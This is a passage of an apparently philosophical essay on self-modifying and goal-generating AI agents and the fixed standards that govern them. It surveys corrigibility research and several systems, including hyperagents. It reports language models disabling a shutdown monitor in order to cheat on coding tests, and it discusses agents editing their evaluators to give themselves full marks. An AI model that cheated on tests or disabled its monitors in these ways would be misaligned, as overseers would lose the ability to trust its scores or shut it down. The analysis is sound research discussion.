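A designer may also want an agent to accept a new goal from outside without any evidence that the goal is better. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how to turn nearly any goal into a *corrigible* one, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. The method first lets the agent refuse updates at no cost. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent in fact accepts:

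reward(action) = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts

Here Q is the action's value under the original goal. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

Suppose the household robot has to fetch a parcel from the porch. Its owner may send a radio signal that changes its goal while it is on the way. The robot could first make a detour to unplug the receiver. The table uses invented values and a bonus of 0.1.

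| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the receiver first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the receiver first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

With its original goal, the robot refuses updates, or unplugs the receiver if it can't refuse them. With the transformed goal, it goes straight to the porch and accepts any update. It has no reason to provoke one, because the bonus depends on its willingness to accept updates, not on whether a signal arrives. But if unplugging the receiver had no downside, the robot would have no reason to leave it plugged in, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that interfering with the channel has at least a small downside for the robot.

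Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. The agent also serves the original goal as well as before until the first update signal, if an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. The film company's bribe would break this condition too. The transformed goal gives the robot no incentive to rewrite itself as the hedonistic agent does. The robot receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so a change of goal would come too late to raise the reward.

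In one of Hudson's simulations, agents had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal nine times in ten. About 90 per cent of the agents with transformed goals accepted the shutdown, compared with fewer than 10 per cent under each of the other training methods. Hudson also gave language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but this fell to 1 per cent when their instructions described the transformed goal. This shows that the models can follow a description of such a goal, but not that training would give them one.

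The robot's own standard leads it to accept the update but doesn't compare the new goal with the old. Whoever uses the channel decides what the robot will pursue next. The reward formula and the definition of a designated channel govern the change, though perhaps only until it happens. If the owner sends an ordinary goal, the robot may well resist the next update. Hudson extends the method to other agents by penalising the robot for creating any that would not accept updates themselves.

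### The rule above the utility function

In these models, the top-level standard is often a scoring or updating rule that governs the agent's current utility function, among other things. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, describes the general pattern by distinguishing a system's rules from the mechanisms that modify them and the criteria used to evaluate the modifications. Koch argues that some criteria must stay stable while a system determinately judges a modification, although the system may modify those criteria later.

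The scoring rule can legitimately be described as part of the agent's real utility function, but the larger function is then the scoring rule under another name. A value learner's formula defines a single function of histories, Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h), which never changes as the agent learns. We could describe the hedonistic robot similarly, using a function of histories that record which utility function it had on each night. Everitt and colleagues' assumptions exclude such functions, though the general idea of a utility function allows them. But the robot's settings file on the first night would contain only the request count, which doesn't explain why the robot was about to delete it.

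The robot might also be able to change its scoring rule. A realistic robot would refuse the hedonistic rule if its successor could then install the function that returns 1 and stop working. A hedonistic robot would refuse the realistic rule if it had to keep the request count under that rule, because it would expect 1.6 instead of 2. Each rule scores higher when judged by itself, and the request count, which both robots started with, is not enough to choose between them.

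## What stays fixed in systems that generate goals or rewrite themselves

The household robot and the Mars rover are hypothetical, but engineers have built systems that choose their own goals, produce their own reward functions or rewrite their own code. For each one, we can ask what can change, what guides the changes, what the system cannot change, and who set that fixed part.

We also need to know whether a system revises its criteria or only its methods. A system revises a *method* when it changes how it pursues a goal or looks for improvements but still judges results by the same measure. It revises a *criterion* when it changes which goals or results it ranks higher. The household robot's new grip was a new method, and its switch from rising skill to usefulness was a new criterion. Working systems can be harder to classify, because the same reward function may be a criterion for one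 program and a method for another.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) counts a system as self-evolving only if the agent itself carries out at least one of the operations that drive its evolution. For each operation, it records whether a person, something prepared in advance, the environment or the agent takes part. It does not record who chose the standard that the operation applies, so an agent that does all its own grading may be using criteria that someone else wrote.

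### Practising whatever improves fastest

*Autotelic* agents set goals for themselves and practise them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built one from a language model that learns by trial and error in a text game called Little-Zoo. Each goal is an instruction in ordinary language, and there are too many for the agent to practise them all equally. It therefore favours goals with high learning progress, which here means the improvement that further practice would bring:

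LP(g) = P(success at g after k more episodes) − P(success at g now)

The agent can't observe its future success, so it instead uses the same formula as the household robot, the absolute change in its success rate over a recent period. Gaven and colleagues call this absolute learning progress (ALP).

Estimating the success rates is the hard part. The agent could stop regularly to test itself on every goal, but this takes too long when there are many goals. It could update its estimate for a goal only after practising that goal, but then it would miss any improvement that carries over from one goal to another. Some earlier researchers had experts sort the goals into groups to deal with this. MAGELLAN instead uses the language model's own representation of each instruction, so changing the estimate for one instruction also changes the estimates for similar ones.

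The agent then picks goals at random in proportion to their ALP, except for a share of choices that ignore ALP. This share falls from all choices at the start of training to one in five. With the household robot's figures (15 points for the blocks, 4 for the dishwasher and 0 for the drawer), the agent would eventually practise the blocks about seven nights in ten and the dishwasher between two and three. It would open the drawer about one night in fifteen, because some choices ignore ALP.

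MAGELLAN's agent mastered every goal in Little-Zoo, which earlier methods failed to do without extensive expert help. Its skills, current goals and estimates of its own competence all changed during training. But Gaven and colleagues chose the pool of goals, the formula for absolute learning progress (ALP), and what the formula was meant to improve, which was the average success rate over all the goals. Given the same competence estimates early and late in training, ALP would rank the goals in the same order. The agent became better at estimating progress but still used progress to choose its goals, so only its methods changed.

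Designers have a reason to keep a rule like this. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that a system that generates its own problems needs some criterion to pick out what it can learn, as opposed to noise or what it already knows. Without one, the system could keep inventing goals forever and learn nothing from them.

### Thirty hours with no task

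Cloos and colleagues point out that in methods like MAGELLAN's, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress. They gave their own agents, called Eko, no such signal. Each agent is an ordinary coding assistant with a simulated body and a folder of text files that serves as its memory. A program starts it with the word "Begin" and prompts it to continue whenever it stops.

During their thirty hours on the island, the agents learned by writing notes, while the language model's weights stayed the same. Many of these notes described methods. For example, one agent wrote that throwing a rock hard enough produces new blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its files and asked it to build towers, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the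 researchers erased that belief.

One agent came closer to revising a criterion. It had claimed a record of fifty juggling cycles, but later checked the timings and found them too short for the cube to have flown at all. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The new rules changed what the agent counted as success at juggling, but not how it chose between juggling and building a tower. We could also say that the agent had only discovered what it meant by juggling, just as the student may have discovered what she meant by a good course.

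It is harder to say why the agent started juggling, but much of the reason seems to be its language model. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents based on six models without giving them a task. Some produced long projects, some investigated their own thinking, and others theorised about their own nature. Certain models followed the same pattern in every run. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also found that models choose goals in distinctive ways, and that none matches the range of human exploration. On the island, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each sign of play as agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although another language model did the scoring.

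An Eko agent therefore seems to have dispositions that work as a top-level standard, though nobody wrote them as a rule for choosing activities. They come from the model's training, and the agent cannot edit the weights that hold them. The model's makers are responsible for the training, but they may never have intended it to produce a preference for juggling.

### Searching for a reward function

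Designers can also search for a criterion instead of writing one by hand, but to do this they have to separate the reward that an agent pursues from the goal that they have for the agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls goals *subjective* when the agent that maximises the reward also holds the preferences behind it, and *objective* when a designer holds them. It cites Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) for the same split between designer and agent. Once the reward and the goal are separate, a designer can try many rewards and keep the one that leads the agent to do best by the designer's measure.

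Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, 2025) searched for a measure of what makes a mathematical concept interesting. Their program builds new concepts from old ones by applying simple rules. For example, it can start from "x times z equals y" and form "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means "x divides y". Most concepts it could build this way are dull, so it needs a measure of interest to decide which ones to develop.

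Each candidate measure is a short Python program. A language model rewrites the better candidates, and in a separate step it extracts useful pieces of code that later candidates can reuse. The search looks for the measure I* that does best on

E[ R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + … ]

where R(t) is 1 if the program reaches a concept on a list of well-known ones at step t, and 0 otherwise. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the measures that came out of this search led to more of the listed concepts than hand-written measures did.

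The program's criterion for choosing concepts changes during the search, but the list determines which changes survive. Suppose one measure leads to 12 concepts on the list, while another leads to 5 of them and to a brilliant idea that no mathematician has had. The first measure will score higher, because the new idea counts for nothing. Tsoukalas and colleagues needed some way to check their results, and rediscovering known mathematics is a reasonable one. But a measure can do well on this test only by leading to concepts that mathematicians have already found interesting.

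Searches can also produce an update rule, which turns an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one such search. A better update rule helps an agent earn more of the same reward without changing what it is trying to earn, as a new reward function would.

### A population of rewards

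Unlike the search for interesting mathematics, *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves reward functions without a list of right answers. One test environment is a card game with nine moves, such as drawing and discarding, and no way to win. Each member of the population is a reward function and a policy that has learned to maximise it. In every generation, *Habitats* scores every policy by every reward. A reward survives if its own policy scores higher on it than any other policy does and beats random play.

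The table shows how this works with three rewards and invented scores.

| Policy | Score for filling the table | Score for holding many cards | Score for drawing often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to fill the table | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Learned to hold many cards | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Learned to draw often | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Random play | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The rewards for filling the table and for holding many cards survive because their own policies do best on them. The reward for frequent drawing doesn't survive, because its own policy scores 5 on it while the policy that learned to hold many cards scores 6, since it has to draw cards to build up its hand. A language model called the Planner then takes the surviving rewards and their scores, chooses up to three parents for each new reward, and describes how it should differ. Another language model turns the description into code.

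Bolouri and colleagues report that the final populations were 1.8 times as diverse in their behavior as those from a version without the Planner. On ten card tasks that had played no part in the evolution, a program that spent 10,000 episodes learning to switch between the evolved policies did better than policies that had learned those tasks from scratch for twice as long.

Habitats evolves its reward functions, but no policy in it ever exchanges one criterion for another. Each surviving policy stays unchanged, together with the reward it learned from, and every new reward gets a new policy trained from scratch. A school's teaching can change in a similar way when teachers retire, even if no teacher changes her mind.

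If we treat the whole population as a single agent, it revises its criteria, guided by the survivor rule and the Planner. The researchers wrote the rule and the Planner's instructions, and neither evolves. The rule also doesn't test whether a reward is worth pursuing. A reward for discarding every card could survive as easily as a useful one if a policy could learn it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so their preferences must have come from evolution. Habitats also produces preferences by selection, but the researchers decided what counts as surviving.

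### Marking one's own work

Several recent systems have a language model set tasks and score the attempts. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model gives the agent a task suited to the current state of the world, adjusts the task as the agent works, and scores the result. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. This training changes how the agent behaves but not how Gemini scores, so the agent revises only its methods.

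*AgentEvolver* (2025) gives the agent more of this work. The agent explores an environment that has no reward function, questions itself to come up with tasks it might be able to solve, and produces its own rewards for them. These tasks and rewards stand in for the tasks it will eventually face, which it doesn't know in advance. The agent can prepare better by inventing better practice tasks, but it doesn't choose the tasks it is preparing for.

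We might doubt whether marking counts as the agent's own if a person told the agent to do it. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) raises this doubt about agents that people program to reflect on their learning. It answers that reflection is intrinsic if the agent, rather than an external mechanism, is in control during learning. This is a sensible test of who does the work, but an agent could pass it while using a standard it has never examined.

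A model can also grade its own grading, as some language models learned to do in 2024. Suppose a model's grades favor long answers. It gives a short correct answer 6 out of 10 and a long correct answer 8, and training on these grades makes its answers longer. If the model then checks the 8, it may well rate the grade as fair, citing the long answer's thoroughness. A third check would probably give the same result. Grading the grades can catch a careless mistake that the model wouldn't repeat, but not a bias that affects both rounds. Frankfurt's comparison with checking a sum had the same difficulty.

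We could add checks indefinitely in principle, but in practice the series ends with whatever the trained model tends to approve, given the wording of the evaluation prompt. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, concludes that self-evaluation is too unreliable to be the only ground for accepting a change to an agent. The paper is a company's design proposal and reports no implementation, but the long-answer example supports this conclusion.

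### Values in a written document

A file called SOUL.md described most of the Eko agents as curious, and they received its contents again at the start of every session. Their general instructions described the files in their workspace as theirs to develop, but SOUL.md ended with an instruction not to modify it. This instruction protects the file only as long as the agent is disposed to obey it, so the file is fixed in a weaker sense than the model's weights are.

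Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further and trains them on a written constitution. In the 2026 constitution, Anthropic invited the models to reflect and comment on it. A model that does so may be able to find real faults. For example, it could use the constitution's teaching on honesty to criticise another passage, much as the woman from the strict sect used the sect's teaching on honesty to judge her elders. The process resembles reflective equilibrium, except that it involves two parties, the model and Anthropic, and Anthropic decides what the text will be.

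A model in use can't amend the constitution or retrain itself on a new version. If the company accepts a model's comment, the change reaches a model through later training. A model's reasons can therefore lead to changes in the values in the text, but the company's judgement guides those changes. As in Habitats, a new criterion may belong to a successor, while the model that proposed it continues unchanged.

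The company should also give more weight to a model's objections to the constitution than to its approval. Approval is weak evidence that the constitution is good, because training on the text made approval likely. An objection is more informative because the model reached it despite that training. The objection could still be mistaken, and the company would need a standard for deciding whether it was.

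### Rewriting the part that does the rewriting

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own program and relies on tests instead of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. It produces many modified versions of itself, tests them on programming tasks, and keeps the successful ones in an archive as starting points for later versions. The same agent does the programming tasks and edits the code, so a version that programs better is usually also better at modifying itself. But the step that proposes each improvement never changes. In that step, a handwritten prompt instructs a language model to read the agent's code and a record of its attempt at a task, then suggest one improvement for the agent to make.

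Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERAGENTS*, argue that a fixed step like this limits how far a system can improve. They call a program that modifies other agents a *meta agent*. If the meta agent is fixed, the system can improve only within the limits of that agent's design. A second meta agent could improve the first, but its own design would then set the limits, and a third would have the same problem. They instead put the meta agent and the *task agent*, which does the work, into one program that can edit all of its own code. They call this program a *hyperagent*. The initial meta agent's instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase.

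A run repeats four steps:

1. Choose one or more parents from the archive.
2. Have each parent write a modified version of its whole program, including its meta agent.
3. Test the new versions on the tasks.
4. Add the versions that work to the archive, with their scores.

The first step uses a fixed formula that favours high scores but also gives neglected versions a chance:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − m))) × 1/(1 + children)

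Here m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and "children" is the number of working versions a parent has already produced. The table shows an invented archive of three versions, where m is 0.5.

| Version | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 | 16% |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 55% |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 29% |

Version A has the highest score, but it is the least likely to be selected as a parent because it already has four children. If the formula had left out the number of children, A would have been selected most often, and the archive might have developed quite differently.

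### What the hyperagents achieved

In one set of tasks, the hyperagents had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. Their score on new papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, where 1 means every prediction was correct. When Zhang and colleagues froze the meta agent, so that the original one wrote every modification, the score was still 0.0 at the end. These figures are medians of five runs.

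The first agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its judgments of the papers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 may have come from learning how to answer. A more informative comparison is with the 0.630 scored by a reviewing program that people built. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.590, and the hyperagents' score was not statistically significantly different from that.

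A robotics task tests the editable meta agent better, because the frozen version also made progress on it. The hyperagents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on rewards for walking forward and were then tested on writing a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, while the frozen version reached 0.213. The hyperagents' rewards almost always taught the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often taught it to stand tall.

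A reward function defines what the robot is trained to maximise. The hyperagent uses reward functions as tools for getting a high score, so it can write any number of them for the robot without changing what it counts as a good one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. They used meta agents from these runs to improve a program that marks solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the accuracy of the best programs had risen by 0.620, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent. The hyperagents had added ways to track their scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to features like these. The fact that these features worked for new tasks also suggests that they are methods, since tracking scores can be useful whatever the scores measure.

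### A reviewer that changed its rules

The hyperagents' rules for judging papers look more like criteria. One of the hyperagents kept notes on how its reviewing had changed.

| Version | Agreement with the conference | Papers accepted | Hyperagent's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | Too harsh |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | Best balance |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | Overcorrected |

After version 66, the hyperagent wrote clearer grounds for rejection and told the reviewer to reject borderline papers by default. It had judged its own standards for a good paper too lenient and changed them. A person who did this would seem to be revising her criteria.

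But the hyperagent found the rules too lenient by comparing the results with the conferences' decisions, and its goal throughout was to match those decisions. The rules were its method for predicting them. If a reviewer came to think that conferences undervalue careful replication studies and started to accept them, its criterion would have changed, and the evaluator would lower its score. Zhang and colleagues say that the task tests whether agents can reflect human decisions, not whether they write good reviews.

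The fixed decisions also allowed the hyperagent to detect its mistake. A model that checked its grading only against its own judgement might have accepted 94 per cent of the papers and rated that result as good.

### The parts that hyperagents cannot edit

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues list what a hyperagent can't control: the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the formula for choosing parents. They kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop the system from gaming its evaluation, and to make runs comparable. Yang's proposal similarly lets an agent suggest changes to itself but doesn't let it write to its evaluator, permissions, audit records or shutdown mechanism.

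The appendix also states that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as hardware, the execution environment or the objective. Hardware limits what a hyperagent can compute, but it doesn't rank versions of the program. The evaluator does, so it is the part of the boundary that works as a top-level standard.

Zhang and colleagues' regress concerns the programs that make improvements. Making the meta agent editable ends this regress, because no further program is needed to improve it. The regress of standards is a separate problem. A hyperagent can rewrite everything it does to get a high score, but it can't assess whether a high score is worth having and act on the result. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is freer in this respect, because it could replace its utility function if the change had higher utility under the old one.

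Zhang and colleagues hope to make more of the system editable, and in a preliminary experiment they let hyperagents edit the formula that ranks versions when choosing parents. Even this may be only a change of method, because if the evaluator stays the same, a better formula is still one that leads to higher scores. Letting hyperagents edit the evaluator would be a much bigger step. A hyperagent that judged its new versions by the edited evaluator could give itself full marks without doing any of the tasks, like the robot that installed a function that always returns 1.

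### The systems side by side

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for agents whose norms arise from their own organisation. It credits learning progress and similar signals with making evaluation less dependent on external rules, but concludes that no agent has yet achieved full autonomy in this sense. The table is consistent with that conclusion, though Eko is a less clear case than the others because no one wrote down the standard by which it chooses what to do.

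| System | What can change | What guides the change | What the system cannot change | Who set that | What it revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | Skills, current goals, estimates of competence | Learning progress | The progress formula and the pool of goals | Researchers | Methods |
| Eko | Activities, notes, small programs | Dispositions of the language model, usually with a file that describes it as curious | The model's weights | The model's makers, through training | Methods, and what counts as success in some games |
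| Search for interesting mathematics | The measure of interest | Number of listed concepts found | The list and the reward for finding its members | Researchers | The criterion for choosing concepts, but not the standard above it |
| Habitats | The population's reward functions | The survivor rule and the Planner | The survivor rule and the Planner's instructions | Researchers | Criteria across the population, but never within one policy |
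| SIMA 2 | Skills and tasks | Gemini's scores | How Gemini scores | Researchers | Methods |
| AgentEvolver | Skills, practice tasks and their rewards | How well practice prepares it for its eventual tasks | The range of eventual tasks | People who will use it | Methods |
| Claude and its constitution | The text, and the values of later models | The company's judgement, with comments from models | The text, for a model in use | Anthropic | Criteria, from one round of training to the next |
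| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's program | Scores on programming tasks | The tests and the prompt that proposes improvements | Researchers | Methods |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Scores on the tasks | Evaluator, task data, language model, number of rounds and, in the main runs, choice of parents | Researchers | Methods |

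## Whether a fixed standard must be the designer's

In most of these systems, the part that ranks everything else is a standard that researchers wrote and the system cannot change. It is tempting to conclude that this has to be so, and that however much of itself a machine rewrites, a *designer-set standard*, one whose content its builder chose, will stay on top. Call this the *designer thesis*. Getting to it from the regress argument takes three steps:

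1. Something in a self-revising agent stays fixed through all its revisions.
2. What stays fixed is a standard that ranks revisions, and not merely a limit on them.
3. The designer chose what that standard favours.

### A chess game with changeable rules

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter argues that every self-modifying system has a level it cannot modify. He imagines a kind of chess in which a player can use her turn either to move a piece or to change a rule. A knight normally moves one square in one direction and two in another, and a player could raise or lower either number by one. The game needs rules for such changes, because otherwise a losing player could turn it into draughts. Those rules could be changeable too. Hofstadter gives each level of rules its own board, where the position of the pieces encodes the rules for the board below. The players can move on any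 board except the top one, since no rules cover changes to it.

Hofstadter then merges all the boards into one. The pieces now show both the state of the game and the rules for moving them, so every move changes the rules and there is no longer a top board. But the players still need conventions for reading a position as a set of rules, and they still take turns. No move can alter these conventions, which make up what he calls the *inviolate level*.

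He thinks minds are similar. In the book extracts in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, he grants that people change their mental rules, and their rules for changing rules, but points out that their neurons keep working the same way. Likewise, a program can appear to rewrite itself when the only program running is an interpreter, which treats the rewriting as a change to its data.

The argument for an inviolate level is convincing if that level is the laws of physics, but less convincing if it is anything more specific. Two chess players can agree to stop taking turns, although no move in the game could bring that about. Surgery can change how a person's neurons work, and a robot with a soldering iron could replace its own processor. The new processor would obey the same physics as the old one, so the physics stays fixed, but no particular circuit or line of code has to.

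### Limits that rank nothing

A limit determines which revisions an agent can make, while a standard ranks revisions as better or worse. If the household robot's memory had room for only a thousand lines of rules, the robot couldn't adopt a criterion that takes up two thousand. But "skill rising fastest" and "useful to others" would both fit, and the size of the memory would give the robot no basis for choosing between them.

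Hardware can influence a robot's revisions without providing a standard for judging them. On a slow processor, a complicated criterion might take so long to apply that the robot meets fewer requests and goes back to a simple one. But the delay counts against the complicated criterion only because the robot judges criteria by requests met. If it judged them by how thoroughly they compared tasks, it would accept the delay. A faulty memory chip might also push the robot's settings gradually downwards, but this is drift, which does not rank the new settings above the old.

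Some hardware works as part of a standard. Suppose a circuit compares the scores of two rules and selects the higher. If an engineer rewired it to select the lower, the robot would prefer rules under which it met fewer requests. A request count in read-only memory is an even clearer case. The test is whether changing the part would change how the robot ranks revisions, given the same facts about their consequences. Adding memory would not change the ranking, so the amount of memory is not part of the standard.

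Hofstadter's argument therefore doesn't establish a permanent standard, because the laws of physics are fixed but aren't a standard for ranking anything. The regress argument establishes a top-level standard only for a given moment.

### Standards that no designer chose

Even if the robot keeps one top-level standard all its life, its designer may not have chosen what the standard favours. A company might train the robot on recordings from ten thousand homes, and the robot might come to rank rules partly by how little noise they lead it to make in the evening. Nobody at the company would have asked for this, and perhaps nobody would have noticed it. The dispositions that led some Eko agents to take up juggling seem to have had a similar origin.

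By choosing the recordings and the training method, the company chose the resulting standard only if it foresaw that standard and chose them for that reason. Parents who choose a school don't thereby choose everything their child learns there. There are also intermediate cases. If the company discovers the preference for quiet in testing and sells the robot anyway, it has accepted a standard it didn't design. And if it would have removed a preference it disliked, the standard has survived partly because of the company's choice.

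A standard that the designer wrote can also be replaced by one that somebody else chose. The neighbour's child could replace the robot's standard by changing a settings file. The film company's bribe gave the Mars rover a utility function that the film company wanted, although the deal was acceptable under the designer's function. And if some aim is part of being an agent, a designer who builds an agent can't leave it out, so the designer doesn't choose that aim, just as someone who draws a triangle doesn't choose to give it three sides.

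### A general AI that changes its final goal

Totschnig argues in his 2020 paper that a sufficiently general AI might abandon the goal its designer gave it. He disputes the claim that a rational agent will never change its final goal. The argument for that claim, which he calls the *finality argument*, is that the agent judges every action by its final goal, and changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. In another version, only a higher goal could justify the change, and by definition no goal is higher than the final one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the danger of an unchanging goal with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paper clips and which eventually turns the whole universe into them.

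One of Totschnig's replies is that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world. Steve Petersen asked whether the machine's products would still be paper clips if it had used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it. He suggested that an exact specification of alloy, shape and size might avoid the problem. Totschnig doubts this, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. Since 1983, for example, the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second. If the theory behind a goal turned out to be confused, the machine would be like a modern chemist with instructions about phlogiston, a substance that burning things were once thought to release. The chemist could either read the instructions as their writers understood them and conclude that nobody can carry them out, or try to work out what the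 writers would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

The household robot could face a milder version of this problem. It may learn that people hint at what they want, and have to decide whether a sigh beside a full sink counts as a request. Its designer wrote the word "request" but never considered sighs. Totschnig concludes that for all practical purposes such an agent determines its own goal, even if the wording never changes. That seems too strong if the robot's new reading is a reasonable account of what the designer meant, because people also learn more about what their aims require without choosing new ones. But the more the reading depends on the agent's later experience, the less the designer can claim to have chosen what the standard favours.

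Totschnig's other reply, which he considers incontrovertible, concerns whether a goal is valid. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only because it serves some value. It would therefore pursue a goal only if it found the goal valid in light of the values it recognised. Those values would depend on where values come from. Totschnig considers the objective world, the AI's own reason, its evolution and its own will as possible sources, and expects the AI to change its original goal in every case.

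Defenders of the finality argument can answer that an agent may understand that a goal lacks justification without being moved to drop it. A miser may understand that money is worth having only for what it buys and still go on saving. The AI will drop an unjustified goal only if it already gives weight to whether its goals are justified. If that concern leads it to drop the goal, then the concern was its top-level standard all along, and the goal it dropped was never final.

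Totschnig could accept most of this. He doesn't claim that the AI would change its goal without any standard, and a disposition to pursue whatever is valid leaves far more open than an instruction to make paper clips. The designer thesis depends on where that disposition comes from. If it comes with general intelligence, as Totschnig believes, no designer chose it. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, in which case an AI might understand the whole debate about values and keep making paper clips. Neither has shown which kind of AI engineers would build. Direct evidence from existing systems was also scarce in 2025, when Ward knew of no work that tested whether an AI system can evaluate itself as an agent and bring itself to change.

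Totschnig also concludes that both the fear of a paper clip machine and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control are unfounded, but his arguments support only a weaker claim, that we can't count on the original goal to last.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis raises a different objection to the finality argument, pointing out that it assumes an agent that always picks the best action and predicts perfectly what each action will do. Real agents run short of time, and many settle for an action that is good enough. Suppose the rover accepts any plan that yields at least 90 rock samples. Keeping its utility function would yield 100, while switching to scenic routes for a smaller bribe would yield 95. If it finds the 95-sample plan first, it will switch, even though the other plan would yield more samples. An agent with an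 inaccurate picture of the world could also change its goal by mistake.

Dennis also describes a tree of utility functions, in which a higher function selects the lower ones. A machine might make paper clips to serve humanity, and switch to making something else once there are enough. She expects Totschnig to object that the function at the root of the tree is still a final goal. But she doubts that such a flexible agent has only a weak kind of autonomy, and she sees no reason why full autonomy should depend on whether a program represents its values as symbols or as numbers. She also finds it unclear whether Totschnig requires an agent to acquire its values for itself. She suggests that if this isn't required, and designers could state human values accurately and build them in, the resulting agent might be both friendly and fully autonomous. That depends on whether a standard can be an agent's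 own when somebody else put it there, a question that also arises for people's first standards.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

People have no designer, but they don't choose their first standards either. Evolution gave babies hunger, fear and an attachment to whoever looks after them, and parents and teachers add much of the rest. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that being programmed rules out having aims of one's own. The computing pioneer Arthur Samuel argued roughly that a computer never wants anything because somebody else programmed it, and that only a machine that had programmed itself from nothing would have desires. Hofstadter replies, in the passages from Rutgers, that people haven't programmed themselves from nothing either, and they plainly have desires.

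Galen Strawson argues that because people cannot create themselves, they cannot have *ultimate* moral responsibility, the kind that would make it just to punish someone in hell for ever. His Basic Argument, which he set out in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), runs roughly as follows.

1. When a person acts for reasons, what she does follows from the way she is, mentally speaking.
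2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, such as values or ideals.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, she must be ultimately responsible for having those principles.
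6. So she must have chosen them too, by means of earlier principles, and so on without end.
7. No finite being can have made an infinite series of choices.
8. So nobody is ultimately responsible for what she does.

Suppose someone praises the student for choosing her courses by interest. The standard that led her to do so, lasting memory, came from a teacher. Strawson would say that she isn't ultimately responsible for the teacher's influence, so she isn't ultimately responsible for the way she chooses courses as a result. She wouldn't be ultimately responsible if a random event in her brain had made her value lasting memory either, because that wouldn't have been her doing.

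Strawson's argument closely resembles the regress of revision, but it goes back through a person's life, whereas the regress of revision concerns the standards an agent has at one time. Mutual support among a person's present standards doesn't answer it directly, since she didn't choose the whole set. A critic can more easily reject the second step. We normally hold people responsible if they understood what they were doing and acted on their own reasons, without asking whether they created their characters. Strawson can reply that this is a less demanding kind of responsibility. If so, his conclusion is compatible with most of what people care about when they ask whether a person governs herself.

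The argument makes no reference to a designer, which matters for the designer thesis. It applies to anyone who began with principles she didn't choose, so if it shows that a robot lacks ultimate responsibility, it shows the same about the robot's designer.

### How autonomy could begin

Autonomy, in the sense of self-governance, is less demanding than ultimate responsibility, but a similar regress threatens it. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Wald (2010) discusses this problem as the *ab initio* requirement, a name he takes from the philosopher Robert Noggle. The requirement is that anything that makes a desire autonomous must itself be autonomous. A newborn has no autonomous attitudes, so if the requirement holds, it is hard to see how she could acquire any.

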